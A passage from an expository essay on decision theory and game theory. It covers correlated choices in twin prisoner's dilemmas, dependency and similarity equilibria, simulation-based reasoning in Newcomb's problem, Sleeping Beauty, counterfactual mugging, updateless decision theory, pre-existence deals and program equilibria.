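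The correlation also depends on what the chooser already knows, as the tickle defence showed. In a counterpart to Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, either 80 percent or 20 percent of people like oneself cooperate, and one thinks the two equally likely. If one cooperates, the probability that most of them do rises to 0.8, so the chance that any other member of the group cooperates is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If one defects, that chance is 0.32. The correlation strength is therefore 0.36, too low to favour cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The majority would have to be larger than about 85 percent for the strength to exceed the required 1/2. Once one learns whether the majority cooperates, the strength falls to zero.

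### Dependency equilibria

If both players reason like this, their beliefs about each other must be consistent. Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed a broader concept, the *correlated equilibrium*. A mediator draws a pair of moves at random from an agreed distribution and tells each player only its own move. The moves can be correlated, but a player who considers disobeying still assumes that the other's move will stay the same, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

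The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had a different idea in the early 1980s, but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He eventually published it in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003). As Spohn (2007), in a shorter paper called *Dependency Equilibria*, defines it, a dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over both players' actions. Any action that has a positive probability must have the highest expected utility for its player, given that the player performs it. If *a* is such an action and *a*′ is any alternative, the condition is:

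Σ P(*k* | *a*) × U(*a*, *k*) ≥ Σ P(*k* | *a*′) × U(*a*′, *k*)

Here *k* ranges over the other player's actions, and the same condition must hold for the other player. Because the probabilities on the two sides can differ, a player who considers switching also revises its expectations about the other. Probabilities conditional on an action are undefined if that action has probability zero, so Spohn gives every action a small positive probability and lets the probabilities of the unwanted ones shrink towards zero.

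In one such equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. The probability that one player cooperates is therefore 3/4 given that the other cooperates and 1/4 given that the other defects. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, either action has an expected payoff of 0.5. The correlation strength is 1/2, as it must be whenever both actions have positive probability, because otherwise one action would have a higher expected payoff. Joint cooperation and joint defection are also dependency equilibria.

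Since both are dependency equilibria, the concept doesn't determine which the players should choose. Spohn proved that any combination of moves at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Some other dependency equilibria are very bad. Suppose two players get 2 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. In one family of dependency equilibria, each player is certain that the other will do the opposite, and both get nothing. Spohn and colleagues leave open how players should choose among equilibria.

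The definition also assumes that both players have the same beliefs about how their actions are related. Treutlein considers this too restrictive unless something makes their beliefs agree, such as repeated play or simulating each other. Agents in separate parts of the universe cannot play repeatedly.

Spohn admits that the concept looks like "causal nonsense", because each player's action seems to depend on the other's. He answers that correlated actions may have a common cause, since beliefs and desires cause people's choices, and the two players' beliefs and desires may have been connected before they chose. This answers the charge of magical thinking, but it wouldn't have persuaded Lewis, who granted that similar prisoners would probably choose alike and still recommended defecting. Spohn also says that players are free to break the connection and that they defect if they do, so a causal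 theorist will ask why any player would keep it.

### Similarity equilibria

Kundu and colleagues start with the strength of the correlation and ask which outcomes are stable. They consider symmetric games, in which every player has the same options and payoffs, and suppose that everyone follows the same strategy. Each player expects that if they switch to another strategy, each other player will make the same switch with probability *s* and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if, given this expectation, no switch would make the player better off. In the general version, *s* can differ between pairs of players.

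If everyone in the prisoner's dilemma defects, an agent who switches to cooperation gives up *c* and gains an expected benefit of *s* × *b*, so switching is worthwhile if *s* is above *c*/*b*. If everyone cooperates, an agent who switches to defection saves *c* and loses an expected benefit of *s* × *b*, so switching is worthwhile if *s* is below *c*/*b*. Universal cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium above this threshold, and universal defection is the only one below it. The threshold is again 1/2 when *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, and it would be 1/10 if *b* were ten times *c*.

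When *s* is 0, nobody follows a switch, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. When *s* is 1, everyone follows, so each player is in effect choosing for everyone, and the equilibrium must be the best outcome they can reach by acting alike.

For values in between, Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the players can lose. Let *n* be the number of players and *R* the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any similarity equilibrium, a player's payoff falls short of that best symmetric outcome by at most:

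*R* × (1 − *s*^(*n* − 1))

To see why, suppose a player considers switching to the best shared strategy. All the others follow with probability *s*^(*n* − 1), and the player then gets the best symmetric payoff. If any of them doesn't follow, the player gets at worst *R* less. Since switching can't raise a player's payoff in equilibrium, the player must already be getting at least the average of these two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

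The guarantee weakens as players are added because it counts only cases in which all of them follow. If *s* is 0.9, the possible shortfall is 10 percent of *R* with two players, 65 percent with eleven, and nearly the whole range with a hundred and one. The calculation also assumes that the players follow independently. If they all had the same procedure, they would follow together or not at all, and adding players would not reduce the chance that everyone followed.

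Cooperation need not become this fragile. In a public goods game, each player can put one unit into a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally among all the players. Everyone contributes in equilibrium if *s* is above 1/3 with two players and above 1/2 with three. The threshold rises with the number of players but never exceeds 2/3. At *s* = 0.9, universal contribution is the only equilibrium even among a thousand players, although the general guarantee is then almost worthless. Each player who follows adds to the pot, so contributing can be worthwhile even if some players don't follow.

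Some games have no similarity equilibrium unless *s* is 0 or 1. One is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie scores 1, a win scores 2 and a loss scores −2. If everyone plays rock, each player gets 1. A player who switches to paper gets 2 if the other stays and 1 if the other follows, so its expected score is above 1. Switching from paper to scissors or from scissors to rock raises the expected score in the same way. Playing at random isn't stable either, because settling on one option makes a tie more likely. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that ideally rational agents would reason this way. The definition presupposes something like EDT, and a causal agent would defect at any value of *s*.

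### A prior that favours simple universes

Both concepts take the correlation as given, but Meulemans and colleagues try to derive it from how an ideal reasoner forms beliefs. In the usual theory, an agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats its own decision-making as outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe *embedded* agents, which have beliefs about whole universes that contain the agents themselves. An embedded agent also predicts its own actions, so an action can be evidence about which universe it is in and about the other agents there.

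Before observing anything, the agent gives each possible universe a probability that falls as the universe's shortest description gets longer. Adding a similar agent to a description takes little extra length because the first agent's specification can be reused, whereas an unrelated agent has to be specified from scratch. Universes with similar agents therefore get extra weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. On this view, agents expect others to reason as they do because they prefer simple explanations.

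The result doesn't show how strong the correlation is. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify an agent and another 20 to specify a copy of it, with each extra bit halving the probability. The copy is then 2^980 times as probable as any particular unrelated agent of the same length. But there could be up to 2^1,000 unrelated agents, which together would be about a million times as probable as the copy. Partly similar agents would gain some weight too, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the correlation strength reaches 1/2. The information could even reflect a negative correlation, since an agent that always did the opposite would be just as informative as a copy.

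The argument also relies on an agent that no one could build, because it has to consider every computable universe and no computer can calculate its prior exactly. Its hypotheses must include the true universe, including the other agents, a condition known as having a *grain of truth*. This is hard to arrange when the other agents are also reasoning about it. Adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses may change the first agent's policy, which must then be added to the second agent's hypotheses, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by using idealised predictors that can reason consistently about agents that use the same predictors, and they prove that such predictors exist as mathematical objects.

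Given a grain of truth, the agents eventually act almost optimally by their own beliefs about how they resemble one another. Those beliefs are correct only under further conditions. For example, an agent that always defects can learn to predict its partner perfectly and still be wrong about what the partner would have done if the agent had cooperated.

### Estimating a figure that no one can observe

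The strength of the correlation is much harder to estimate when the other agent is out of reach. It is the difference between the probability that the other agent cooperates if the chooser cooperates and the probability that it cooperates if the chooser does not. The chooser makes only one of these two choices and, with a distant agent, never learns what the other did. A critic can fairly say that the estimate is mostly a guess, and that someone who wants to cooperate can always guess high enough to justify it.

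Similarity is sometimes measurable when the agents are nearby. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) considers players who each submit a policy to act for them. Before acting, each policy receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. If both cooperate only when the difference looks small, a player who makes its policy more inclined to defect also makes it look more different, which causes the other to defect more often. In one example, a player who defects 20 percent of the time makes the other defect 10 percent of the time, and loses more than it gains. Cooperation is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which a causal agent can accept. But this works only because both policies see the signal, and agents receive no such signal about others in an unreachable galaxy.

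Kundu and colleagues found that how often two language models agreed depended mainly on which set of questions they answered. They warn that even a measured score may be merely a "persuasive label" if it has no bearing on the decision at hand.

The best reply is that everyone has to guess how strongly the choices are correlated. Treating them as independent is also a guess, because it sets the correlation at exactly zero. Spohn and colleagues argue that this assumption is extreme and unrealistic, and that game theorists have rarely felt a need to justify it. Treutlein interprets the probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief rather than as measurable frequencies. People often have to act on such beliefs about things they can't observe, and here they need only decide whether the correlation is above or below *c*/*b*.

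This reply shows that zero isn't a neutral default, but it doesn't supply a better number. Someone who thinks the strength could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 still has to pick a single estimate before applying a threshold of 1/2, and that choice decides the answer. Larger benefits lower the threshold but don't remove the problem. If the benefit is a thousand times the cost, a strength of 0.002 is enough, but a chooser who knows almost nothing about the other agent can hardly tell 0.002 from −0.002.

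## Agents who may be simulated or may not exist

The correlation between two agents' choices is easier to judge when one agent predicts the other by running a copy of it. But an agent that knows it is being predicted this way must also consider that it may be the copy.

### Being the predictor's copy

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor runs a detailed simulation of the chooser, as in Drescher's version, and fills the opaque box only if the simulated chooser takes that box alone. The simulation is reliable only if the simulated chooser sees the same boxes and thinks the same thoughts as the real one. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, concluded that someone looking at the boxes cannot know whether they are the real chooser or the simulated one. If they are the simulated one, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave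 it empty.

Let *p* be the probability that the chooser is the copy, and suppose that the chooser cares only about how much money the real person receives. A copy that takes one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. A real person who takes one box gives up $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking one box when:

*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000

This holds whenever *p* is above 1/1001, or about 0.1 percent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) covers the case where the two possibilities are equally likely. Taking one box is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

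The choice does not influence the past in this argument. When a reader of the forum essay *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that this was backward causation, the reply was that the chooser may be acting before the predictor decides. The argument also weakens Nozick's example of the silent friend behind the opaque box. Neal points out that if the chooser is a simulation, the friend may not be there. A friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking only the opaque box, presumably because the friend may also be part of the simulation.

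The argument applies only if the predictor runs a copy of the chooser, which many predictors would not do. Nobody facing the statistical predictor in Neal's 2026 paper, which relies on facts such as birthplace, has reason to think they are inside a simulation, so *p* is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argues that a truly reliable predictor could not rely on such facts. People could base their choice on whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even or odd number of letters, so the predictor would have to know them in enough detail to have made another copy of them. In an earlier blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson described the chooser as leading a "double life" inside the predictor's head. This is plausible if the predictor is almost never wrong, but a predictor that is right three times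 in four would not need such detailed knowledge of the chooser.

Neal's argument also assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that anything that functions like a mind has a mind's experiences. If simulations have no experiences, people who know that they are conscious also know that they are not simulated. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead identify with anything that behaves exactly as the agent does, even a prediction in someone else's mind. This would extend the argument to predictors who do not simulate anyone, but few causal theorists will accept that they might be a prediction.

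The copy must also care about money that only the real person will receive. Aaronson assumes that the two share common interests. Suppose instead that each cares only about its own money, and that the predictor switches off the simulation as soon as it has chosen. The copy gets nothing whatever it does, and the real person gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If the chooser has probability *p* of being the copy, taking both boxes is better by an expected (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is positive for any *p* below 1. For the same reason, a selfish causal agent defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma even if it does not know which twin it is.

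### How likely one is to be the copy

A less reliable predictor makes *p* harder to calculate. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor flips a coin. If it lands tails, she simulates the chooser and acts on the result. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box. She is therefore right 75 percent of the time, so the expected value in advance is $750,000 for a plan to take one box and $251,000 for a plan to take both.

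There is one chooser if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A "halfer" keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, splits it between the two choosers, and concludes that the chance of being the copy is 1/4. A "thirder" treats all three possible choosers as equally likely and concludes that it is 1/3. Both figures are far above 1/1001, so the halfer and the thirder make the same choice here. If the transparent box held $400,000, however, they would choose differently. Taking one box would still be the better plan in advance, worth $750,000 on average rather than $650,000. The thirder would follow that plan, because 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000, but the halfer would take both boxes, because 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000.

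Piccione and Rubinstein proved in the 1990s that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, a causal thirder can always follow the policy that looks best in advance, although they may be able to follow other policies too. Neal shows that the best policy may be to randomise if the predictor runs several simulations because each is somewhat unreliable. For example, if the predictor follows the majority of three simulations, each of which randomises independently, taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times is worth about eight cents more than never doing so.

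Cooper and colleagues ask whether one can redescribe every problem of this kind as a problem about copies. In one example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose twice without remembering the first time. For each choice, Theodora behaves as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority five times out of six and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one original, and assign a probability of 1/7 to being the original. Versions of this method work if Theodora's chance of cooperating changes smoothly with Dorothea's. If it changes abruptly, then in some cases no reasonable belief about which copy one is will always let CDT agree with the policy that would be best to choose in advance. The method is ingenious, but Theodora isn't simulating anyone, and Dorothea's only reason to believe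 that she might be is that the belief leads to a good result.

### Deciding without a probability

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they let her sleep from then on. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Halfers think that on waking she should put the probability of heads at 1/2, and thirders think it should be 1/3.

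Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets this dispute aside and asks what Beauty should do. (Reasoning is "anthropic" if it starts from the fact that one exists, or from one's place in the world.) Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants money only for some cause. On Sunday she can work out that buying at £*x* will cost the cause £*x* if the coin lands heads and earn it £2(1 − *x*) if it lands tails, since after tails she will buy twice. The average gain is £(1 − 1.5*x*), so she should buy at any price below 67p.

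Sleeping Beauty's answer depends on what she cares about. Armstrong also considers a version with no original sleeper, in which the experimenters create one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, all in identical rooms.

| What she cares about | Expected value of buying at £*x* | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| **A cause, or the total welfare of her copies** | 1 − 1.5*x* | 67p |
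| **The average welfare of her copies** | 0.5 − *x* | 50p |
| **Only the person with her own body** | 0.5 − 0.75*x* | 67p |
| **Herself after tails, and whichever copy exists after heads** | 0.5 − *x* | 50p |

The last two rows describe two kinds of selfishness. Someone who identifies with her body attaches no value to a world in which only the other copy exists, while someone who identifies with her psychology counts that copy as herself.

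We can't tell from the price Beauty pays what she believes about the coin. Suppose again that the money goes to a cause. A thirder who follows CDT gives tails a probability of 2/3, considers only the coupon in front of her, and pays up to 67p. A halfer who follows EDT also pays up to 67p, because she expects to buy twice if the coin landed tails. A thirder who follows EDT pays up to 80p, because she counts the second waking both in her probability for tails and in the number of coupons she expects to buy. If the coupon cost 75p, she would buy it and the cause would lose 12.5p on average.

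Armstrong derives the prices in the table from three principles. First, an agent can commit itself to a later decision if its later self remembers the commitment and wants the same things. Second, how a problem came about is irrelevant, so people created in a laboratory should decide as they would if an earlier self had planned for them. Third, identical agents who know they will decide alike should treat two problems the same way if the possible joint decisions and payoffs are the same. A causal theorist can object that the third principle, which only the selfish cases depend on, assumes evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want everyone else, including their own future copies, to follow it.

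Armstrong introduces *linkings* to cover agents who are not identical. A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, if two prisoners both believe they will choose alike, both cooperate and the belief is true, but if both believe they will choose differently, both defect and the belief is false. Under *anthropic decision theory*, an agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities that an outside observer would give to each possible world.

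In Newcomb's problem, this lets a selfish agent take one box. The real chooser and the copy both accept that they will choose alike, in which case the real one gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The copy gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to object. Unlike the causal argument, this argument doesn't require the copy to care about the real person.

Armstrong also applies the theory to Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who thinks like a thirder about the size of the universe. Physicists don't yet know whether there are a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher is almost certain of the larger number, because it would include far more people in the philosopher's position, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. Suppose the small universe would contain one such philosopher and the large one a trillion trillion.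 A selfish philosopher who follows Armstrong's theory will bet only at even odds, because the others' winnings don't matter to a selfish person. One who wants to increase total welfare will accept the long odds, since in the large universe a trillion trillion philosophers all win the same bet. These two philosophers can't link their decisions, because they would bet differently even if they believed the decisions were linked.

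Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and does not claim it is the ideal theory of choice. Identical agents can't gain at one another's expense by following the same strategy, but different agents may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation. Armstrong assumes that they have a fair method for doing so, which leaves a large gap in the theory.

### Paying for a rescue that has already happened

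An agent can also reason about situations that never happen. In a problem based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment, but can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether the agent is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of dying at $1,000,000. On average, an agent who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who would not pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

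Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they are in the city. The evidential agent already knows that it is safe, so paying would give it no new evidence except that it is $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will usually leave them behind. A causal agent would pay if the driver judged it by simulating its arrival in the city, because it might then be the simulation. It doesn't have this reason to pay if the driver judges it by reading its face.

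Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in the first box behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent can see inside both boxes, and both are full. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who take only the second box nearly always end up much richer.

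Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they heard about the game early enough. An agent that predictably acts as though it had bound itself gets the same benefit without needing advance notice or using resources to bind itself. An agent that gives in to the temptation to take the $1,000 will usually find the second box empty, and they add that such agents are left to die in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

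Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. One explanation is that the problems are described differently, with money in plain view in the box problem and a dying person in the driver problem. Another is that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved one's life. This moral explanation is strong because a causal theorist can approve of keeping promises without approving of one-boxing. If the driver were a machine that only wanted its passengers to burn $1,000 on arrival, far fewer people would feel obliged to do it. The comparison shows that intuitions about the two cases conflict, but not which intuition to give up.

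### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), by Vladimir Nesov, describes a case in which the agent who pays never receives anything, unlike the hitchhiker, who has been rescued. A perfectly honest predictor tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The offer will never be repeated, and the agent learns of it only after the toss.

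Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who would refuse has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying only costs $100. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes causal and evidential agents as *dynamically inconsistent* because they would see the value of agreeing to pay before the toss but refuse after tails.

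One of Nesov's readers proposed a more realistic version of counterfactual mugging. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets for a $10,000 prize, and comes to your house when only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him, but other readers pointed out that Bob is a friend whose future favours are worth having. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him. Unless he would have, the case is only about repaying a friend for a sensible purchase.

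A causal agent can justify paying if it is uncertain about its self-location, meaning whether it is the real agent or a simulated copy. If the predictor works by simulation, then after heads it must run a copy of the agent that believes the coin came up tails. An agent who hears "tails" may be that copy, in which case paying would cause the real agent to receive $10,000. If the agent is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is $4,950 again. Paying is worthwhile as long as the chance of being the copy is above 1/101. The problem is harder when the predictor doesn't need a copy and the coin really did land tails.

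### Updateless decision theory

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays in the hard version too. It begins by fixing a *prior*, a set of probabilities for how the world might be before it makes any observations. It then lists every policy it could follow and gives each one a score. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy *f* as:

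EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible history of the world, U(*E*) is its value, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows policy *f*. The agent picks the policy with the highest score. When an observation arrives, it does what the policy prescribes without recalculating the scores.

In counterfactual mugging, the prior gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. The expected value is $4,950 for the policy "pay if asked" and zero for "refuse if asked". When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it follows its policy and pays. The observation determines which part of the policy applies, but the policy's expected value still includes the heads outcome.

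Dai's original version of UDT scored one action at a time, given the agent's latest observation. That isn't always enough. Suppose that two copies of an agent wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one presses a red button and the other a green one. The agent in room 1 can't tell which button is better without knowing what the agent in room 2 will do. If the agent instead chooses a whole policy, such as red in room 1 and green in room 2, both copies can follow that policy without communicating. *UDT1.01* (2024), a forum essay, calls the version that scores single actions UDT1.0 and the one that scores whole policies UDT1.1. The preferred version of FDT also chooses among policies.

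Scoring every policy takes far too much computation. If an agent has two options at each of ten steps and sees one of two signals after each, it could face 1,023 different situations. It would have to compare 2^1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. UDT is therefore a standard for judging decisions, and nobody has found a practical way to compute the decisions it recommends.

### Why pay after losing?

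The usual defence of paying is that agents who would pay do better on average. If an agent faced a hundred such offers, it could expect to pay $5,000 and collect $500,000. But Nesov's offer comes only once, and an agent that has seen tails knows it will collect nothing.

Armstrong accepts part of this objection in *Acausal trade* (2017). An agent that thinks about such offers in advance has a good reason to turn itself into one that pays, because the change is profitable at that point. An agent that first considers the matter after hearing "tails" has no such reason. It is lucky not to be committed to paying and would gain nothing by acting as if it were, so on this view it needn't pay.

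A supporter of UDT can answer that the agent should never have stopped caring about the heads outcome. Some describe an updateless agent as one that always cares about every possible world, in proportion to how likely it initially seemed. Such an agent doesn't regard its $100 as wasted. However, this justifies paying only if the agent has those values, and most people care about what actually happens.

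*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers another interpretation, in which paying is a way of cooperating with one's past self. The advice is still to pay, but the reason resembles the reason for keeping a promise and comes from outside decision theory. This makes paying seem less absurd, but it also weakens the duty to pay, because Nesov's agent never made a promise and has to honour one that its past self would have made if asked.

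### Which prior, and how much arithmetic?

An agent can't apply UDT without first choosing a prior, and a different prior can reverse the recommended action. In Nesov's problem, the agent refuses to pay if its prior probability of heads is less than 1/101. If the prior includes the fact that the coin will land tails, paying is worth −$100.

A reader of Nesov's post sharpened the difficulty by inventing "No-mega", an equally trustworthy predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay the first predictor. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, with probability *n* that it is No-mega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *n* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *n* is below about 33 percent.

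An ordinary agent who is talking to the first predictor can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent can't, because its policy has to do well by the original probabilities. Another reader replied that there might just as easily be a third predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay, so the two imaginary predictors cancel out. They do if the prior treats them alike, but someone has to justify that prior. An agent could use the beliefs it held just before the toss, but it may have had none about such predictors. If it uses its childhood beliefs instead, it commits to a policy based on beliefs it has since found to be false.

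Choosing a prior is even harder when the uncertainty is mathematical. Suppose that the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with an odd digit counting as tails. An agent that can't calculate the digit has the same reason to commit itself as it had with the coin. But if the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads.

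Armstrong replaces the coin with the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. Most people are briefly unsure whether this is true, but Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to commit oneself then instead of checking. The example is persuasive, but the ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because looking at a coin is easier than multiplying, and an updateless agent still pays after it has looked. The example shows that the prior has to include some mathematical facts and leave out others. If it included all of them, the agent would also refuse to pay in the case of pi. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for judging uncertain mathematical statements, and acknowledged that how to handle mathematical uncertainty was an unsolved problem.

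### How much an updateless agent can learn

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, despite the name. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent must state the probability of red. The best policy is to give the proportion of red among the remaining balls. The agent begins with 1/2, says 4/9 if the first ball is red, and keeps adjusting as an ordinary reasoner would. In any problem where nobody reacts to the agent's policy, choosing the best policy in advance leads to the same actions as updating on the evidence and then choosing.

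The two approaches differ when someone does react to the policy. An updateless agent can respond to evidence in any way its policy allows, but it can't use the evidence to revise the probabilities it used to choose that policy. If those probabilities were badly wrong about which predictors exist, the agent will keep making payments that benefit it only in worlds it has learned are not real.

*UDT1.01* traces much of the slow progress on UDT to this problem. In principle, an environment could reward one exact policy and punish every other, and any policy could be the rewarded one. An agent that takes every such environment seriously cannot learn what to do, because by the time it discovers which policy is rewarded, it may already have departed from it. The essay proposes considering a smaller class of environments, in which an agent can learn from experience who is predicting it and how well.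 One could object that this brings updating back. The essay's answer is that UDT always depended on a huge amount of information about the environment, which its supporters had put into the prior without explaining where it came from. This criticism is fair, and it means that the agent's good results in the standard examples depend on someone having given it the right prior.

### Deals with agents who never exist

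If an agent should ignore the fact that a coin landed tails, perhaps it should also ignore the fact that it exists. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist, one that values gardens or one that values paintings. Each cares about what it values even if it never exists. Whichever one exists can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the other values. Before the toss, a mutual promise to do this would have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 to each of them. Both would therefore want the deal, even though it requires the agent that exists to make a sacrifice for one that never will exist.

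Armstrong calls such bargains pre-existence deals. With only two possible agents, the terms amount to maximising the total value of gardens and paintings. If every possible agent takes part, the terms must give some weight to every possible set of values. They can't depend on who turns out to exist, because the agents settle them without using that information. Every agent that does exist would then maximise the same joint utility function, with its own values as only one small part, so there would be no separate trades left to make.

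Armstrong argues that an agent has no reason to accept a pre-existence deal. The case for becoming an agent that takes one box, or one that pays in counterfactual mugging, is that the change is profitable at some point in the agent's life. Accepting a pre-existence deal is never profitable, because any agent that can consider the deal already exists and has nothing to gain from it. An agent that rejects the deal will also never wish it had accepted, so it has no incentive to change its decision theory later. Armstrong adds that even if an ideal functional agent ought to accept, humans are not such agents and needn't accept the deal or build agents that do.

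The terms would be very hard to settle in any case, because the agents would need to share a prior over everyone who might have existed and decide whether to include agents whose existence is logically impossible.

Armstrong's argument works if what matters is whether an actual agent could ever have profited from the commitment. A strict follower of UDT will find the argument harder to accept, because such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging even if it never had a chance to commit. To reject pre-existence deals, it has to start from a prior that already assumes it exists, and it needs a reason to assume this but not the result of the coin toss.

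Armstrong allows some exceptions. If someone simulated both agents before either existed and let them negotiate, agreeing would benefit the simulations, and so perhaps an agent that is unsure whether it is one of them. An agent could also benefit from joining if a large network of existing agents had adopted the joint utility function and enforced it. Finally, some philosophers believe that the worlds in which one was never born are as real as this one. If they are right, someone who cared what happened in those worlds would have a reason to make deals with their inhabitants, but this would be ordinary acausal trade, because the other party would exist.

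## How much computing it takes to predict another agent

Newcomb's problem needs only one good predictor, because the chooser already knows how the predictor behaves. Acausal trade needs two, since each side gives something up only if it expects the other to do the same. If both sides predict by simulating each other, they may never reach a decision. Suppose A decides by running a simulation of B and copying its choice. This works if B always cooperates or always defects. But if B decides in the same way as A, the simulated B has to run a simulation of A, which has to run a simulation of B, and so on without end, however fast their computers are.

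Game theorists study this problem with *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program and the programs read each other's source code before they choose. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a set of programs a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest program that supports cooperation dates from the 1980s. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, if one player submits this program, the other gets 1 by submitting it too and at most 0 by submitting anything else.

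A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself just has to compare two texts, which takes almost no computing and can't start a loop. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this kind of cooperation brittle, because two such programs defect against each other if their texts differ even by an extra space. Players who can talk beforehand can avoid this by agreeing on a text, but civilisations in separate galaxies have no way to do so.

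Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support almost any division of the gains. One player could cooperate every time and the other only 60 percent of the time, for average payoffs of 0.2 and 1.4. The first player would accept this if the alternative were mutual defection, which pays 0. So players who can read each other's code perfectly still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

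### Cooperating at random to end the loop

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simple program that avoids endless simulation. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance *e* of ending the chain. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players cooperate every time.

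The chain takes exactly *n* runs with probability (1 − *e*)^(*n* − 1) × *e*, and its average length is 1/*e* runs. If *e* is 0.01, each player's program sets off a chain of 100 runs on average, including its own. The length varies widely. An agent limited to 500 runs would reach that limit before the chain ended about 0.7 percent of the time, and would then need a default choice.

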